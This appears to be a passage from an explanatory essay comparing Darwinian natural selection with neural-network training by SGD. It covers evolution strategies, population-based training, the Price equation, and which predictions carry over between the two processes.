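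*Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) supports Godfrey-Smith's claim that reproductive competition is a core attribute of the clearest cases of Darwinian populations. Competition here means roughly that more offspring for one individual leaves less room for another's. The replicator equation tracks only each type's share, so it can't show whether individuals compete in this way. In the earlier population of types A, B and C, type A kept its 500 members while its share fell to a tenth. If the habitat had room for only 1,000 individuals, A would have dropped to about 100 members, but the shares would have been the same. The savings accounts are like the population without this limit, since no account takes money from another.

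Godfrey-Smith's later book, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, places Darwinian processes on a spectrum from paradigm cases to marginal ones, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A process's place on the spectrum depends on factors including how faithful inheritance is, how much variation there is, how strongly individuals compete, and how far reproduction depends on an individual's own traits rather than on luck, such as a lightning strike.

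### Side by side

| | Natural selection | Training by SGD |
|---|---|---|
| What carries the distribution | Rivals that are alive at the same time | Repeat runs that mostly never happen |
| Where variants come from | Mutation and recombination, without regard to fitness | A step computed from the loss, on a random batch |
| Whether losers exist | Yes, as individuals with fewer or no offspring | No, since nobody builds the networks that a step passes over |
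| What one step learns from the environment | How many offspring each individual left | The slope of the loss for every weight |
| Whether fitness depends on rivals | Often | No, if the training data are fixed |
| What sets the temperature | Population size | Learning rate, batch size, amount of data and gradient noise |
| What sets the prior | The pattern of mutation | The architecture, the starting weights and any penalty in the loss |

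The first and third rows have practical consequences. A population keeps its less fit types for a while, so it can readapt quickly if old conditions return. Suppose an old type has shrunk to 1% of the population when the climate changes back and makes it twice as fit as the others. Its odds of 1 to 99 double every generation, so it becomes the majority after seven generations without any new mutation. A training run has no such reserve. If the training data change, the network has to move its weights from their current values.

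The fourth row favours training. In the one-mutant model, a test gives at most one bit of information, whether the mutant's line survived, while one gradient computation gives a slope for every weight. Natural populations narrow the gap by testing many mutations in many individuals at once.

The last two rows show why calling both processes tempered sampling tells us little about how they work. A population's temperature depends on its size, while SGD's depends on settings an engineer chooses. The priors also differ. Doubling all mutation rates leaves the neutral distribution unchanged, but doubling the scale of a network's starting weights can change which solution it reaches.

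### Evolution strategies and population-based training

Two training methods fall between the columns of this table. Evolution strategies keep one central set of weights, score many randomly altered copies of it and move it towards the copies that scored well. Population-based training trains several networks at once by gradient descent. It periodically replaces the weights and settings of networks that are doing badly with those of networks that are doing well, making small random changes to settings such as the learning rate.

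The network with one weight shows how evolution strategies work. Its average loss is half the squared distance from 3, plus a constant. With the centre at 0, one altered copy has a weight of 0.1 and the other −0.1. Without the constant, their losses are 4.205 and 4.805. Dividing the difference in loss, −0.6, by the distance between the copies, 0.2, gives −3, which is the true slope at the centre, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the centre to 0.3. The method takes this gradient step by comparing the losses of competing copies, without differentiating the loss.

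An evolution strategy has rival copies that get different scores, but it lacks inheritance. Godfrey-Smith's test for heredity requires parent and offspring to be more alike than individuals drawn at random from the two generations. In an evolution strategy, every new copy is the new centre plus fresh noise, so all the new copies have the same parentage and none inherits distinctive traits from a particular old copy.

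Population-based training does better on these tests, and the Price equation separates the effect of selection from that of the gradient steps. Suppose four networks have one weight each, at 5, 7, 9 and 11, and the best value is 3. Each takes a gradient step that halves its distance from 3, which gives 4, 5, 6 and 7. The worst network then copies the best, leaving 4, 4, 5 and 6. The average weight falls from 8 to 4.75, a change of 3.25.

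How much of that drop is due to selection depends on whether we count the copying or the gradient steps first. If we count the copying first, it lowers the average by 1.5 and the gradient steps lower it by another 1.75. If we count the gradient steps first, they lower it by 2.5 and the copying lowers it by another 0.75. Godfrey-Smith discusses both ways of splitting the Price equation and thinks neither is better in principle. The ambiguity disappears for a single run, which has no copying, and for fixed types, which don't change between parent and offspring. Practitioners usually allow many gradient steps between copies, so the gradient steps account for most of the change in the weights whichever we count first. Copying matters more for the learning rate and other settings that ordinary gradient steps don't change.

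| | One SGD run | Best of ten runs | Evolution strategy | Population-based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals exist together | No | Yes | Yes, for one step | Yes |
| Rivals reproduce at different rates | No | No, one is kept | Partly, as unequal pulls on the centre | Yes |
| Offspring take after their own parent | No offspring | No offspring | No | Yes |
| Source of improvement in the weights | Gradient | Gradient | Differences between scores | Mostly gradient |

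By these criteria, population-based training is a Darwinian population, though a marginal one, in which individuals acquire most improvements during their lives and then pass them on.

In *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning*, Frank instead places algorithms on a spectrum according to how widely they gather information. Methods at one end take slope and curvature from a single setting of the weights, and methods at the other take both from many alternative settings. Frank counts plain SGD as partly population-based because a batch samples many local slopes, and Adam because its record of recent steps stands in for a population. This ordering is useful for choosing an algorithm, but the population in a batch differs from an evolving one because it consists of training examples, which do not reproduce.

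### When a shared equation supports a prediction

The analogy can still be useful, because two systems can differ in almost everything and still allow reliable inferences from one to the other. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the philosopher Mary Hesse's way of laying out analogies, which helps to tell strong ones from weak ones. It puts the two systems in columns, with matching items side by side. Horizontal relations are the similarities between the columns. Vertical relations connect the items within a column, for instance as cause and effect.

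In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does. He pointed to many similarities between the planets but had little idea how any of them leads to life. Engineers, by contrast, can find the stresses in a structure under torsion by measuring the flow of water through a model made of pipes. Water and steel have little in common, but the same equations govern the flow and the stresses, so the measurement gives the answer within the limits of the idealisation.

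A shared equation does not guarantee that two processes are the same kind. Nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tiny tuning forks and searched the light they emit for the frequency patterns of a vibrating string, but quantum theory later gave the spectra an entirely different explanation. *Analogy* (not Gentner's work of the same title) argues that attempts to characterise good analogical inferences by their form have failed, and that scientists treat analogies as facts about the world. Each prediction about selection or training therefore has to be checked separately, and it carries over if everything it depends on is present in both processes.

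### Predictions that carry over

**Fit against volume.** In both processes the long-run odds depend on a candidate's score divided by the temperature, plus the logarithm of how much room it takes up. Suppose that one candidate has ten times as much room as another but a lower score. They are equally likely when

ln 10 = (difference in score) / T

In the earlier population, where mutation favoured the less fit type by 10 to 1, selection and mutation balance at about 232 individuals. Suppose a network has a broad minimum with ten times the volume of a sharp one, and the sharp one's summed loss is lower by 1. The formula then gives a balance temperature of 0.43. A sampler would favour the broad minimum above that temperature and the sharp one below it. For SGD the number is only a guide, because the noise is uneven and so no single temperature applies.

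**A ceiling on evidence.** A Moran population of 101 reflects about 100 observations' worth of evidence, however long it evolves. Fixed-rate SGD has a ceiling of the same sort. For one weight, the variance of SGD equals the variance of a posterior based on

2B / (ηc)

training examples, where B is the batch size, η the learning rate and c the gradient noise. With B = 100, c = 1 and η = 0.2, that is 1,000 examples, even if the data set has ten million. Increasing the batch size or lowering the learning rate raises the ceiling, as a larger population does in evolution.

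The rule that free fitness never falls in a constant environment follows from a theorem about Markov chains. SGD with a constant learning rate is also a Markov chain, so if it has a stationary distribution, the theorem applies to the distribution over runs. This prediction is secure, but it doesn't depend on a comparison with evolution, since the theorem also applies to card shuffling.

Both processes tend to reach common phenotypes or functions before rare ones. This is because many genotypes map to the same phenotype, many parameter settings map to the same function, and both searches stop early. The explanation doesn't use Bayes's rule, so the prediction would hold even if lines 2 and 4 were false.

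Predictions about speed transfer only roughly between evolution and training. Both take longer to cross a barrier when there is less noise. But a population can cross a fitness valley through double mutations, which have no counterpart in a single set of weights.

### Predictions that do not carry over

Recombination is the clearest case. If two useful mutations arise in different asexual lineages, the lineages compete, and one of the mutations is usually lost until it arises again. Sex can combine both in one descendant. A theory of when sex is advantageous therefore makes predictions about populations, but this problem never arises in SGD, because each step changes every weight at once. The closest equivalent to mating is averaging the weights of two trained networks, which can destroy what both learned, as in the earlier example with output uwx.

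Conflict among genes does not carry over either. Most genes in a sexual organism get into half of its eggs or sperm. Suppose that a rare gene gets into 90% of them but reduces its carriers' offspring by 40%. Its copies then multiply by

(0.9 / 0.5) × 0.6 = 1.08

each generation. The gene spreads by 8% a generation while it harms every organism that carries it. This can happen because genes reproduce partly on their own account. The weights of a network do not. Each weight moves according to the slope of one common loss, so no weight gains by making the network worse. An argument that uses selfish genes to predict conflict inside a trained network would need some other route by which parts of the network get copied at different rates.

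Arms races and stable mixtures, like that of hawks and doves, occur only when fitness depends on the rivals. They can occur in training when a program plays against copies of itself, but not in training on a fixed data set.

Some comparisons also pair the wrong processes. In the forum question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) objects that evolution produced the brain's architecture and learning rules, whereas gradient descent is itself a learning rule. It would then be more natural to compare gradient descent with learning within a lifetime. One reply suggests comparing it with the movement of the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims straight for longer when conditions are improving and otherwise tumbles in a random direction, and so drifts up a gradient of food.

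In another reply, Steven Byrnes largely accepts the objection but still uses evolution to illustrate that training a system on a reward does not guarantee that the system will have an explicit goal of maximising that reward, or even know what the reward is. This point depends very little on the analogy, because a single counterexample is enough to show that optimisation does not always give a system the goal it was optimised for, whatever equation the process follows.
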